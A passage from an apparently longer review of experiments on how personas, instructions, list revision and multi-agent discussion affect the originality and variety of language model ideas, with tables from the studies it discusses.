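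The creativity description, however, did not raise judged creativity, and it lowered judged originality. This goes against the prediction that a plain instruction should work as well as a role. The biographies did better than the instruction even though they never mention creativity.

The wording of the instruction may explain why the model produced more useful but less original ideas. It specified uses that are both unexpected and practical, but most of its hints were about practicality: the object must resemble what it replaces, the structure must hold, and the laws of physics must not be broken. Moon and colleagues did not try a short request for rare and surprising uses, which would have been a fairer comparison with the personas. The task-only prompt also included the phrase "creative alternative uses", so they measured the benefit of saying more about creativity to a model that had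 already been asked for it.

The gain from random personas does not seem to require a persona. In the step-back condition, the model restated the question in more general terms, answered that version, and then listed uses. This condition's scores for judged originality, creativity and utility were within 0.04 of those for random personas. Both prompts may simply keep the model from listing the uses it would otherwise give first.

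### What the five rounds add

Since the creativity description and the five-round prompt share a definition and hints, the difference in their results comes mostly from the repeated lists and the scolding. With the five-round prompt, distance-based originality rose from 11.25 to 17.15 and judged creativity from 2.71 to 3.19, while utility fell by a full point. A likely reason is that the first four lists use up the easy ideas. A model that has already suggested a plant pot, a pencil holder and a lantern, and is then told that these are disappointing, has to suggest something less obvious.

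In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, one round of revision also raised originality but reduced the variety of ideas. Moon and colleagues found more variety after five rounds by most of their measures. They counted a fixed number of uses per list, so writing a shorter list the second time could not lower a model's score.

Compared with the task-only prompt, the five-round prompt raised distance-based originality by 6.36 points and lowered utility by 0.92. Evolved personas raised originality by 2.82 points and lowered utility by 0.22. The personas gained about twice as much originality for each point of utility lost, but the five-round prompt gained more in total. Some loss is hard to avoid on this test because the most common uses of an object are usually also the most practical. When Moon and colleagues asked for common uses, the utility score was 4.86.

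The two methods can be combined, but their effects overlap. Evolved personas alone raised judged creativity by 0.38. When Moon and colleagues added them to the five-round prompt, the personas raised it by 0.20, with no further loss of utility. The gain in distance-based originality shrank from 2.82 to 0.50, which is within the margin of error. The effects of Duan and colleagues' role prompts and step-by-step reasoning overlapped similarly on exam questions.

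### How far to trust the judge

Moon and colleagues' instructions to their judge define creativity in nearly the same words as the creativity description and the five-round prompt. Both prompts therefore in effect showed the model the marking criteria, which a model given only a persona didn't see. This may have helped the five-round prompt, but it can't have helped much by itself, because the creativity description contained the same definition and didn't improve scores.

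Moon and colleagues checked the judge against two people who had rated 139 human answers. For originality, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the raters' average, close to the 0.67 between the two raters. For utility, the correlations were 0.60 with the average and 0.75 between the raters. Moon and colleagues describe the judge's scores as noisy and rely on them most for originality.

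They report no such check for overall creativity, though the scores give reason to want one. For the three objects with human answers, the judge gave people's alternative uses an average creativity score of 2.07, lower than the 2.29 it gave the model's common uses. Yet it rated the human answers much more original, at 2.78 against 1.84. The creativity score evidently reflects something besides originality and usefulness, possibly how neatly an answer is phrased.

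### Nonsense personas

To check whether the extra length of a biography explained the gains, Moon and colleagues replaced the content words in real personas with invented ones, keeping the length the same. Invented words then appeared in the answers, as in "shield from nasnorn rain". Moon and colleagues deleted these words before scoring because an embedding model would rate them as highly original.

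For the book, the fork and the tin can, the results were as follows:

| Prompt | Valid uses | Originality (judge) | Creativity (judge) | Utility (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 97% | 2.37 | 2.78 | 4.39 |
| Nonsense personas | 66% | 2.59 | 2.37 | 4.19 |
| Random personas | 99% | 2.52 | 3.03 | 4.35 |

Nonsense scored as well as a real person on judged originality. Taken alone, the originality scores could suggest that a persona's content is irrelevant and that any strange text will move a model away from its usual responses. That may be partly true, and it would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that roles as different as a merchant and a schoolchild all raised originality.

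Real personas, however, raised judged creativity, while nonsense lowered it. The content of a real persona therefore seems to help the model produce ideas that are both sensible and unusual. At the least, adding several hundred words is not enough by itself to raise the score.

Nonsense personas are a poor control for prompt length because they also damage the answers. A third of the uses were invalid, and deleting the invented words reduced some of the others to fragments, such as the single word "press". A judge sensitive to phrasing would give those lower scores. If length had a small benefit, this damage would have hidden it. A passage of ordinary prose about the weather would have been a better control, since the model could have read it without starting to write gibberish. On a second test, of open-ended requests such as jokes and advice, only 12 percent of the answers with nonsense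 personas were valid, so the control is uninformative there.

### Choosing people who are far apart

Moon and colleagues' main interest was in sets of personas. If each session gets a different person, as Deng and colleagues recommend, it ought to matter whether the five people resemble one another. They started with 997 biographies and converted each one to an embedding. They then measured the distance between any two biographies *a* and *b* as

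$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{(a-b)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-b)}$$

where Σ records how the embeddings in the pool usually vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance. It gives less weight to differences that are common in the pool and more to differences that are rare. The distance-based originality scores use the same formula, with Σ calculated from answers instead of biographies.

One method of selection picks the five personas whose closest pair is as far apart as possible:

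$$\max_{S}\ \min_{a,b \in S,\ a \neq b} d(a,b)$$

where *S* is any set of five. The program lists all 496,506 pairs from the farthest apart to the closest and links them one at a time. As soon as five personas are all linked to one another, it stops, and no other five can do better. The smallest distance within the set was 20.98, compared with 13.67 for the five random personas.

A second method looks for five personas that represent the pool, so that about 90 percent of the biographies are close to one of them. The two aims conflict, because the five personas chosen for distance are at the edges of the pool and were close to only 0.5 percent of it.

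Selection can only find personas already in the pool, so Moon and colleagues also generated new ones. In each round, a program drew small groups of personas at random and picked two parents from each group: the most isolated persona and the one in the most sparsely populated region. A language model criticised each parent, suggested unusual traits to add, and rewrote the biography. The new persona joined the pool if it was clearly more isolated than its parent and in a sparser region, or if it ranked in the top quarter of the pool on both measures. The pool grew to 1,869, and the five personas chosen from it for distance are the "evolved personas" in the first table. Their smallest distance was about 24.4.

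One evolved persona is Andris, a retired Latvian lieutenant colonel who arranges flowers competitively, plots his flower beds on topographic charts, treats pests as a "tactical insurgency" and builds garden sculptures from industrial scrap metal. He is very different from the people in the other biographies, but he is also eccentric and inventive, and he already finds new uses for old objects. If the other evolved personas resemble him, their higher creativity score may come from an implied request for odd ideas, just as the word "eccentric" may have helped Dumas and Dunbar's poets. The procedure never used AUT scores, but it included a request for idiosyncratic people.

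Selecting for distance without evolution is a cleaner test, and it did not improve judged creativity. The five most distant people in the original pool scored 2.92, while the random five scored 2.96. This fits with Deng and colleagues, who predict a gain only in variety.

### Variety depends on the measure

Moon and colleagues report that evolved personas raised diversity by 78.8 percent over the task-only prompt. They measured diversity as the size of the region the answers span after the embeddings are rescaled, as in the Mahalanobis distance, and reduced to five dimensions. The table below compares this measure with two others from their appendices, the average cosine distance between answers and the number of distinct categories per valid use when people sorted the answers.

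| Prompt | Extent (rescaled) | Cosine distance | Categories per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 0.188 | 0.288 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.202 | 0.331 |
| Personas selected for distance | 1.96 | 0.202 | 0.357 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.214 | 0.431 |
| Five-round prompt | 5.15 | 0.179 | 0.503 |
| Five-round prompt with evolved personas | 6.11 | 0.197 | 0.580 |

Evolved personas increased variety on all three measures. The increase was 14 percent in cosine distance but 50 percent in the number of categories, and the headline figure is the largest of the three. The 25 uses for an object fell into about 7 categories with the task-only prompt and about 11 with evolved personas.

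On the main measure, answers from the five-round prompt appear far more varied than those from any set of personas, and they cover more categories than those from any other single method in the table. But by cosine distance, they are more alike than answers from the task-only prompt. Perhaps the scolding pushes the model towards specialised uses that serve different purposes but are described in similar words, though Moon and colleagues do not explore the discrepancy. There is firmer evidence that personas increase variety, since they outperform the task-only prompt whichever measure is used.

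It is less certain that distance between personas causes distance between answers. Across 14 sets of personas, the two correlated at 0.40 on the AUT, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78. More convincing evidence comes from six pairs of sets that Moon and colleagues made, which differed only in whether the program had picked representative personas or distant ones. The distant personas gave more varied answers in all six pairs, on both the AUT and the test with open-ended requests.

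Personas written for the task did better still on some measures. The model first invented five people suited to thinking of uses for everyday objects, and noted which materials, needs or settings each should concentrate on. Their answers covered 0.561 categories per use. Judged originality was 3.29, the highest of any condition without the five rounds and slightly above the five-round prompt's 3.17. Utility was 3.59, higher than with the five rounds, and judged creativity was 3.05, a little lower than with evolved personas. These short descriptions combine a role with an instruction about where to look, and the instruction may account for much of the improvement. Telling the model to consider five different materials and settings, without inventing anyone, might produce a similar list.

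### Lists of unrelated nouns

Personas barely changed the score on the DAT. The model scored 89.13 with the task alone, 89.15 with random personas, 89.15 with nonsense personas and 89.48 with evolved ones. Moon and colleagues present the rise from 89.13 to 89.48 as evidence that their method carries over to other tasks, but they say in a note to their full results that such small differences don't support a ranking. The model already scored higher than about 96 percent of people on this test, so a role had little room to raise its score.

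Instructions made a large difference. The score was 77.46 with an instruction only to write ten nouns, and adding "randomly" raised it to 81.02. The test's standard instruction, to write nouns as unrelated as possible, raised it to 89.13. Another prompt with the same aim, an instruction to write "common" nouns and avoid any shared topic, scored only 86.05. So a plain description of the goal accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and its exact wording mattered more than the presence of a persona.

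These scores measure distances within a single list. Moon and colleagues collected 35 lists under each condition, and many of the same words recurred across lists. With the task alone, the ten most frequent words made up 53 percent of the words the model wrote. With random personas, the share fell to 44 percent. The personas therefore made different sessions less alike without improving any one list, as the sampling-cue account would predict. This effect does not require a persona either. A prompt that made the model reason in two different ways and then choose between the answers cut the share to 23 percent and raised the score to 90.62.

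### Jokes, vows and advice

Personas affected variety most on five everyday requests, which Moon and colleagues took from a collection called Infinity-Chat. The model had to tell a joke about electric vehicles, write the first verse of a wedding vow, explain Apple to someone who has never heard of mobile phones, give a tip for managing a team, and describe cats in three words. It answered each request 50 times per condition. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request, so a lower value means more varied answers. The next column estimates how many completely different answers would be as varied as the 50 real ones, and the last column gives the judge's quality rating out of 5.

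| Prompt | Similarity | Effective number of answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.946 | 1.39 | 4.84 |
| Random personas | 0.864 | 2.17 | 4.43 |
| Personas selected for distance | 0.840 | 2.40 | 4.13 |
| Evolved personas | 0.798 | 2.81 | 3.48 |

Without a persona, 50 answers had about as much variety as one and a half distinct answers. Evolved personas doubled that variety, but the quality rating, which appears only in an appendix, fell by more than a point. Moon and colleagues say in the main text that the gains did not sacrifice adherence to the task, citing the 99.2 percent of answers that were valid. Validity is a weak test, though, because any coherent attempt at the request passes.

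It is hard to know how much weight to give that loss of quality. The judge's ratings correlated at only 0.16 with the average of about 25 human raters, and the judge may have marked down a joke in the voice of a Latvian officer as a poor fit for a simple request. Still, the ratings fall steadily as the personas get further apart. On the AUT, the limit of five words per use kept the characters' voices out of the answers. A wedding vow has no such limit, and a user who wants a different idea for the vow may not want it in a character's voice.

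Combining evolved personas with the two-way reasoning prompt restored the quality rating to 4.86 but removed most of the variety. Similarity rose to 0.900, and the effective number of answers fell to 1.81. In the prompt's final step, the model chooses the better of two answers, and it may choose the same safe joke regardless of its persona.

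## Experiments on the variety of ideas across many sessions

On the DAT, personas made sessions less alike but did not improve individual lists. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, tried 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for new products that college students could buy for under $50, to find prompts that would make the ideas more varied.

### One persona for a hundred ideas

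For nearly every prompt, Meincke's team ran ten sessions of 100 ideas each and calculated the average cosine similarity between ideas from the same session. A lower figure means more variety. They compared these ideas with ones that Wharton MBA students had come up with for the same task.

| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students' ideas, pooled | 0.243 |
| List revision | 0.255 |
| "An extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
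| Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| A promised $200 tip for novel ideas | 0.374 |
| No role | 0.377 |
| "The most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| "An entrepreneur" | 0.406 |

The Steve Jobs prompt lowered similarity by only 0.009, below the threshold of about 0.01 that Meincke and colleagues give for statistical significance, though they describe the prompt as effective. Small changes in wording had larger effects. When they added a request for bold, unheard-of ideas and the sentence "I know you can make these ideas good" to the Steve Jobs prompt, similarity rose to 0.411, higher than with no role. Dropping "extremely creative" from the entrepreneur prompt raised similarity by 0.058, so the adjective may have had more effect than the occupation, as may also be true of Dumas and Dunbar's eccentric poet.

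This design also couldn't show much about variety across sessions, because every Steve Jobs session used the same persona and the score compared ideas within a session. The students' ideas came from many people, which gave them an advantage that Meincke and colleagues acknowledge.

List revision, in which the model makes its short titles bolder and more different from one another before expanding them, did far better than any persona. However, its figure of 0.255 comes from a later version of GPT-4 than the one used for the other prompts, because the original version could not handle such a long task. The model also skipped the revision in about 15 percent of runs, and the researchers excluded those runs.

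A second test used the later version for both list revision and the prompt with no role, in sessions of about 1,200 ideas. It estimated how many different ideas each prompt could ever produce, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how often they catch them again. In the simplest model, if there are *T* equally likely ideas, *N* draws will on average give

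$$U = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

different ones. With *T* = 4,700 and *N* = 1,200, *U* is about 1,059, so roughly 12 percent of the draws are repeats. Meincke and colleagues worked in the other direction. They counted 11.7 percent repeats with list revision and 13.8 percent without it, and estimated totals of about 4,700 and 3,700 ideas. These totals are rough, since some ideas are much likelier than others. One collapsible laundry hamper appeared 30 times in a sample of about 1,200 ideas from different prompts. List revision also lost its advantage after about 750 ideas in a session.

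### Counting kinds of idea

Deng and colleagues gave each session a different persona, in line with their theory of knowledge partitioning. They recruited 121 people online and dropped 22 who had spent over a tenth of their time outside the survey window, where they might have consulted a chatbot. The remaining 99 each submitted ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o then did the same task in 99 sessions with no persona, 99 with famous innovators from the fitness industry as personas, and 99 with invented personas drawn at random from a public collection. In every session, the model's context included its earlier ideas.

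The researchers considered cosine similarity a poor way to compare people with models. Two people suggested eating more fruit, but one added "to strengthen the body" and the other listed apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. Their answers had a similarity of only 0.37. GPT-4o proposed two different products, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, but described both in terms of sensors, tracking and a companion app. Those answers had a similarity of 0.71. Because people vary their wording more than the model does, the measure exaggerates how much more varied their ideas are.

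Deng and colleagues therefore sorted ideas by meaning. Each idea gets one label for the fitness goal it serves, one for the psychological need it meets and one for the form of the product. There are 9 goals, 9 needs and 10 forms, making 28 categories and 810 possible combinations. Their example compares two ideas with these labels:

| | First idea | Second idea |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cardio and endurance | Strength and muscle |
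| Need | Progress and mastery | Progress and mastery |
| Form | Subscription or coaching | Smart equipment |

The first idea might be a coaching service that sets a runner weekly targets, and the second a dumbbell that records each lift. Each idea has three labels and they share one, so together they cover five categories. They count as two combinations because their sets of labels differ, and the distance between them is 2 out of a possible 3.

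GPT-4o labelled all the ideas, including its own. When Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled them, its labels matched GPT-4o's 77 percent of the time and ranked the conditions in nearly the same order. The result therefore doesn't seem to come from using a language model as the judge, although both models could make the same errors.

Embeddings can exaggerate the human lead, depending on how researchers use them. Deng and colleagues repeatedly compared ten people with ten default sessions and expressed the gap in standard deviations. The gap was between 5.0 and 6.8 on their three category measures. It was 16.4 on an embedding measure that compares each idea with the average of all the others, but 4.6 on one that counts two ideas as the same only when their similarity is very high.

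Differences in style explain only a small part of the gap in variety in the student-product data. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, had another model rewrite 200 student ideas and 200 GPT-4 ideas in the same flat catalogue style. Between 80 and 90 percent of the gap remained. The students' ideas were therefore more varied than GPT-4's, though a particular embedding score may exaggerate the difference.

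### Famous innovators and randomly drawn people

The famous personas included Phil Knight, a founder of Nike, and Chip Wilson, the founder of the yoga-clothing company Lululemon. The others included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, a hospice nurse supervisor and an award-winning ink chemist. Deng and colleagues call this second set "ordinary", meaning only that nobody picked its members for their inventiveness or knowledge of fitness.

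| Source of ideas | Categories (of 28) | Combinations | Categories in ten first ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 | 14.29 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 23 | 89 | 8.71 |
| GPT-4o, famous personas | 27 | 164 | 12.32 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 27 | 208 | 14.05 |

Both sets of personas made the ideas more varied, and the ordinary set produced exactly as many combinations as the people did. In samples of ten, however, people produced slightly more combinations than sessions did (59.2 against 57.4).

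The last column of the table gives the average number of categories covered by the first ideas from ten sessions or ten people, before anyone could get stuck on a theme. The model's first ideas were about as varied as people's when it was given ordinary personas, but much less varied without a persona, as we would expect if personas act as sampling cues.

The comparison does not show that fame itself is a handicap, because the two sets of personas also differed in inventiveness and field. Most of the famous personas were associated with fitness, while the random ones came from many fields. A set of famous composers, chefs and generals might have done as well as the ordinary people.

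Terwiesch and colleagues provide a check on this, again with products for college students. They compared five sets of personas, from near-identical business undergraduates to characters such as a Mars colonist and a sentient cloud. The business undergraduates, the most ordinary personas, produced the least varied ideas. Wealthy professionals, such as hedge fund managers, produced more varied ideas, and a mixed set of students, including a jazz musician and a veteran in a wheelchair, produced more varied ideas still. A set that included falconers and yo-yo champions did not improve on the mixed students, and the set with the sentient cloud did significantly worse than them.

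Differences among the personas therefore seem to matter more than how ordinary each one is, but only up to a point. When Terwiesch and colleagues mapped the ideas, they found that the more eccentric personas had shifted ideas into areas that people rarely explored, but the ideas formed new clusters there. Eccentric personas can still increase variety, as the evolved personas in the previous section did, including a flower-arranging Latvian officer.

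### The cost within a session

An unusual starting point did not keep a session varied. Deng and colleagues counted how many categories each session had covered after each of its first ten ideas, and fitted a straight line to the counts. The slope is the number of new categories per idea, which could be at most 3, if every idea had a new goal, need and form.

The slope averaged 1.020 for people and 1.023 for the model without a persona, so they ran out of new directions at almost the same rate. Ordinary personas lowered the slope to 0.875, which amounts to between one and two fewer new categories over the nine ideas after the first. Famous personas had no significant effect on the slope (0.985), perhaps because they gave the model fewer everyday details to keep returning to.

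This narrowing was small compared with the gain from different starting points, since the ordinary personas still had far more combinations in total. It matters more to someone who runs one session than to a company that runs a hundred, because a user who adopts one persona and asks for ten ideas gets the narrowing without the benefit of other people's starting points.

### Revising the list

Deng and colleagues used list revision to counter this narrowing, and also gave people an equivalent procedure on a survey page. Only 83 people remained in that condition after exclusions, so the researchers compared them with the first 83 participants or sessions in each of the other conditions.

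| Source of ideas | Combinations, standard procedure | Combinations, list revision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

The model produced 22 percent more combinations with personas and list revision together than people did working in the ordinary way. The same procedure did not help people, which Deng and colleagues compare with the finding that telling people not to think of a white bear makes them think of one.

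Revision alone doesn't explain all of the model's gain. In the standard procedure, the model wrote full ideas one at a time, but with list revision it planned all ten together. The persona version also told it to consider what the character would value and how the character would approach each idea. To separate some of these changes, an experiment in the appendix had the model revise lists it had already written one idea at a time. This raised the count from 85 to only 103 without a persona and from 190 to 203 with ordinary personas, about a quarter of the original gain in each case. Much of the benefit probably comes from planning with short titles.

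The model also has to compare the ideas with one another. Terwiesch and colleagues told GPT-4o twice to make each of 100 ideas bolder, without asking it to make them different from one another. Variety fell sharply, evidently because the model kept making ideas bolder in the same way. For example, it gave many of the products a scent.

### Newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same prompts and personas. For comparison, humans produced 14.29 categories in ten first ideas and 208 combinations overall.

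| Measure and persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ideas, none | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 |
| First ideas, famous | 12.32 | 14.11 | 12.99 |
| First ideas, ordinary | 14.05 | 14.11 | 13.05 |
| Combinations, none | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Combinations, famous | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Combinations, ordinary | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Combinations, ordinary with list revision | 264 | 274 | 263 |

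GPT-5.6 Sol's default first ideas were very similar. Ten of its sessions covered 4.22 categories on average, and the minimum, if all ten proposed the same kind of product, is three. Deng and colleagues suggest that training for reliability and instruction-following may be pushing models towards one preferred answer. But Gemini's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's, so the similarity may be specific to OpenAI's newer model. Both newer models did, however, produce fewer combinations than GPT-4o over a whole set of sessions without a persona.

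Personas were therefore at least as useful as before, but it mattered less which kind the researchers chose. Ordinary personas led famous ones by 44 combinations with GPT-4o, but by only 26 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 19 with Gemini. On first ideas, the lead disappeared. Famous personas also began to narrow sessions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they lowered the slope from 0.992 to 0.815, almost exactly as much as ordinary personas did. One possible reason is that newer models play a named founder more thoroughly and keep returning to that founder's line of business.

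Even the remaining lead is less certain than it looks. For many comparisons, Deng and colleagues drew 100 random groups of ten sessions and tested the difference between the groups' averages. These groups reuse the same sessions, so drawing more groups lowers the p-value without adding evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this test favoured ordinary personas on combinations with p < 0.001, but a test that reshuffled the sessions themselves gave p = 0.07 for the lead of 26.

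### Variety without a persona

Terwiesch and colleagues tested giving each session a different prompt with no person in it, which Deng and colleagues did not try. They used GPT-4o and the student products. For each method that varied the prompt, they ran 20 sessions of 100 ideas, each with a different addition to the prompt, and drew 100 ideas at random from the total. Diversity here is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so a higher score means more varied ideas.

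| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students' ideas | 0.773 |
| A different student persona in each session | 0.757 |
| A new solution to a problem that a student had identified | 0.739 |
| A different design constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| List revision | 0.698 |
| A different Shakespeare sonnet in each session | 0.686 |
| Standard prompt | 0.679 |
| Making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
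| Standard prompt, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The sonnets are a better control for prompt length than the nonsense biographies described earlier, and they made almost no difference to the variety of ideas. A persona must therefore be doing more than adding unfamiliar text to the prompt.

Prompts with design constraints instead of personas achieved about 70 percent of the personas' gain in variety. One constraint was that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope, and another was that it must work without electricity. These are plain instructions, so much of the variety that personas add seems to be possible without role play.

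The standard prompt also assigned a role, however. It addressed the model as "a creative entrepreneur", and the persona sessions replaced the entrepreneur with a student. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of 20 different roles over one role used 20 times. This also explains why personas beat list revision here, although list revision had won easily in 2024, when the prompts gave every session the same persona.

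Diversity fell from 0.679 to 0.452, the lowest score in the table, when Terwiesch and colleagues took a single idea from each of 100 sessions. A model that writes 100 ideas in one session eventually has to go beyond the ideas it produces most often, but a model that writes one idea per session does not. Most people who ask a chatbot for an idea are closer to the single-idea sessions than to the long sessions in these experiments.

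Changing the model was also about as effective as changing the persona. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756, almost the same as GPT-4o with its 20 student personas. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, not significantly different from the students' score.

Personas can even reduce variety. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Boussioux and colleagues in which people and GPT-4 proposed business ideas for reducing waste. Random personas made the ideas more alike than using no persona did in all four comparisons. In one, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560. Expert personas made little difference. It is unclear why this result is the opposite of the one for student products, but the difference is a good reason to measure the effect on a new task before relying on it.

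### Comparing models with people

Tasks differ in how much room they leave for variety. Slogans of six words will resemble one another more than novels do, whoever writes them, so a raw diversity score for a model is hard to interpret. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, divide the model's diversity by that of people doing the same task:

$$\rho = \frac{1 - \kappa_A}{1 - \kappa_H}$$

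Here $\kappa_A$ is the average similarity between two of the model's answers, and $\kappa_H$ is the average between two people's answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. For example, the similarity of slogans for a new smartphone averaged about 0.926 for GPT-5.4 and 0.596 for people, so the ratio is $(1 - 0.926)/(1 - 0.596)$, or roughly 0.18.

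These experiments tested three models on smartphone slogans, the AUT and very short stories. The human answers came from 95 people for the slogans, 109 for the AUT and 87 for the stories. The models gave one answer per request, so these results, like those for the first ideas above, show how much starting points vary.

The personas were personality profiles with no biography. Psychologists commonly describe personality using five broad traits, the Big Five. Giving each trait two settings, such as outgoing or reserved, makes 2⁵ = 32 profiles. Azad and Baten told the model to write as a person with each profile and combined the answers.

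| Task and model | Ratio, no profile | Ratio, 32 profiles | Gain from profiles | Gain from temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.309 | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.143 |
| AUT, GPT-5.4 | 0.526 | 0.507 | −0.018 | 0.014 |
| AUT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.121 | 0.146 |
| Slogans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.673 | 0.960 | 0.287 | 0.254 |
| Slogans, GPT-5.4 | 0.179 | 0.927 | 0.749 | 0.163 |
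| Slogans, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.660 | 0.926 | 0.265 | 0.141 |
| Stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.486 | 0.699 | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Stories, GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.616 | 0.244 | 0.048 |
| Stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.446 | 0.724 | 0.278 | 0.023 |

The profiles raised the ratio in eight of the nine pairs of model and task. The exception was GPT-5.4 on the AUT, where it fell slightly, but within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 also had the largest gain, on slogans, so a persona's effect on variety depends on the task even within one model. No ratio reached 1, though Claude's ratio for slogans was close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance.

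The last column gives the change from the lowest temperature tested to the highest (0.3 to 1.0 for Claude, 0.7 to 1.3 for the other two). Higher temperature helped in all nine pairs, but the profiles helped more in seven. The average gain was 0.29 from profiles and 0.13 from temperature. This comparison favors temperature, because the profiles were tested at 1.0 and many users already have that setting. There is also a limit to how far temperature can be raised. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, the number of combinations rose only from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 much of the output was gibberish.

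Some of the gain from profiles may come from differences in style rather than ideas. The story prompt told the model to let the personality affect tone, imagery and pacing as well as creative choices, and all of these affect embeddings. An anxious narrator and a cheerful one could tell the same story about a parachute that fails to open, and the two versions could still get a low similarity score. Azad and Baten compared plot summaries for stories written without profiles, and the models' ratios rose by 0.07 to 0.14, so part of the sameness was in the prose. The gains in the table, however, were measured with embeddings of the full text.

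For the AUT, they also sorted answers by the underlying use, much as Deng and colleagues sorted fitness products. Without profiles, the ratios were 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude and 0.94 for Gemini. These are much closer to 1 than the ratios in the table, but a model can have a ratio near 1 and still repeat ideas far more often than people do. If two people gave the same use 1 percent of the time and two sessions of a model did so 7 percent of the time, the ratio would be 0.93 divided by 0.99, or 0.94, even though the model repeated uses seven times as often.

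Azad and Baten also estimate what this sameness costs a user when other people draw on the same model. If *X* others use it for the same task, the share of an idea's distinctiveness that the user loses is

$$1 - e^{-X(\kappa_A - \kappa_H)}$$

as long as the model's answers are more alike than people's. For GPT-5.4's slogans, the difference in the exponent is 0.331, so ten other users would cost someone 96 percent of the value of being distinctive. The profiles reduce the difference to about 0.03 and the loss to about 26 percent. The direction is plausible, but the percentages are not reliable. The formula treats a difference in average similarity as the chance that two slogans clash, and two slogans can both praise a camera without anyone confusing them.

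### Whether the extra ideas are any good

All these experiments measure variety, not quality. A set of useless ideas can be extremely varied, and Meincke and colleagues give the example of a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart. Deng and colleagues leave the question of how their measures relate to novelty, feasibility and usefulness to later work. Azad and Baten recommend using their ratio alongside measures of quality.

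Terwiesch and colleagues measured quality only for ideas that GPT-4 wrote without the varied personas. They asked college-age Americans how likely they would be to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40.4 percent for students' ideas, 46.4 percent for GPT-4's, and 49.3 percent for GPT-4's when the prompt included successful examples. GPT-4's ideas were much less varied than the students', but they still included 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas among all 400.

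In the same data, the farther a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to say they would buy it. Personas that lead a model to ideas far from its usual ones may therefore produce more products that few people want. For the everyday requests in the previous section, an LLM judge's quality ratings also fell as the personas grew further apart. Variety could still help if it led to a few outstanding ideas, since a company can discard the rest. To find out whether it does for products, researchers would have to ask customers about the ideas that the personas produced.

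## Experiments in which several roles discuss a task

In the experiments described so far, each persona worked alone. *LLM Discussion* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model becomes more creative when several roles read and respond to one another's ideas. (These are not the Lu and colleagues who mapped the Assistant Axis.) Every participant was a copy of GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it tried to separate the effect of the roles from that of the discussion.

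### How the discussion works

Each copy of the model, called an agent, has its own prompt and its own record of the conversation. GPT-4 wrote ten roles for the agents, including a startup founder, a digital nomad and a customer, and gave each one a speciality and a mission. The visionary millionaire specialises in financial success and forward thinking, and the environmentalist's mission is to promote eco-friendly solutions. Four agents keep their roles for five rounds:

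- In the initiation phase (round 1), each agent learns that it is in a group discussion with teammates and writes a first list of ideas.
- In the discussion phase (rounds 2 to 4), each agent receives the others' lists from the previous round and writes a new one.
- In the convergence phase (round 5), each agent reads the others' lists once more, with an instruction to finalise its answers.

Each agent submits its own final list. No agent merges the lists, and the agents do not vote, although Lu and colleagues describe the result as a collective conclusion.

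In one published discussion, an environmentalist, a creative professional and two futurists looked for uses for an umbrella. The environmentalist first suggested shelters for small animals, and a futurist suggested an umbrella that plays music to the rhythm of the rain. After reading the other lists, the environmentalist suggested birdhouses and wind chimes made from the spokes. In round 3, it proposed a scavenger hunt, a storytelling circle, a community art project and a wellness retreat. All four ideas also appeared in its teammates' lists from the same round, which it had not yet seen. Its final list repeated the ten ideas from a teammate's previous list in the same order, with shorter wording. One futurist's final list repeated the environmentalist's previous one.

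### What the judges preferred

Lu and colleagues used the AUT and three other tests. The Instances Test involves naming things that fit a description, such as round things, and the Similarities Test involves saying how two things are alike. The Scientific Creativity Test includes tasks such as improving a bicycle. GPT-3.5 scored the answers, and 42 people rated a sample. The table gives average originality out of 5. "Debate" is an earlier method from Du and colleagues in which agents without roles check and correct one another's answers.

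| Test | One agent (LLM judge) | Debate (LLM judge) | Discussion (LLM judge) | One agent (people) | Debate (people) | Discussion (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 3.47 | 3.73 | 4.44 | 2.50 | 3.80 | 3.84 |
| Instances | 2.46 | 2.61 | 3.65 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 3.46 |
| Similarities | 2.66 | 2.81 | 3.29 | 1.97 | 1.90 | 2.96 |
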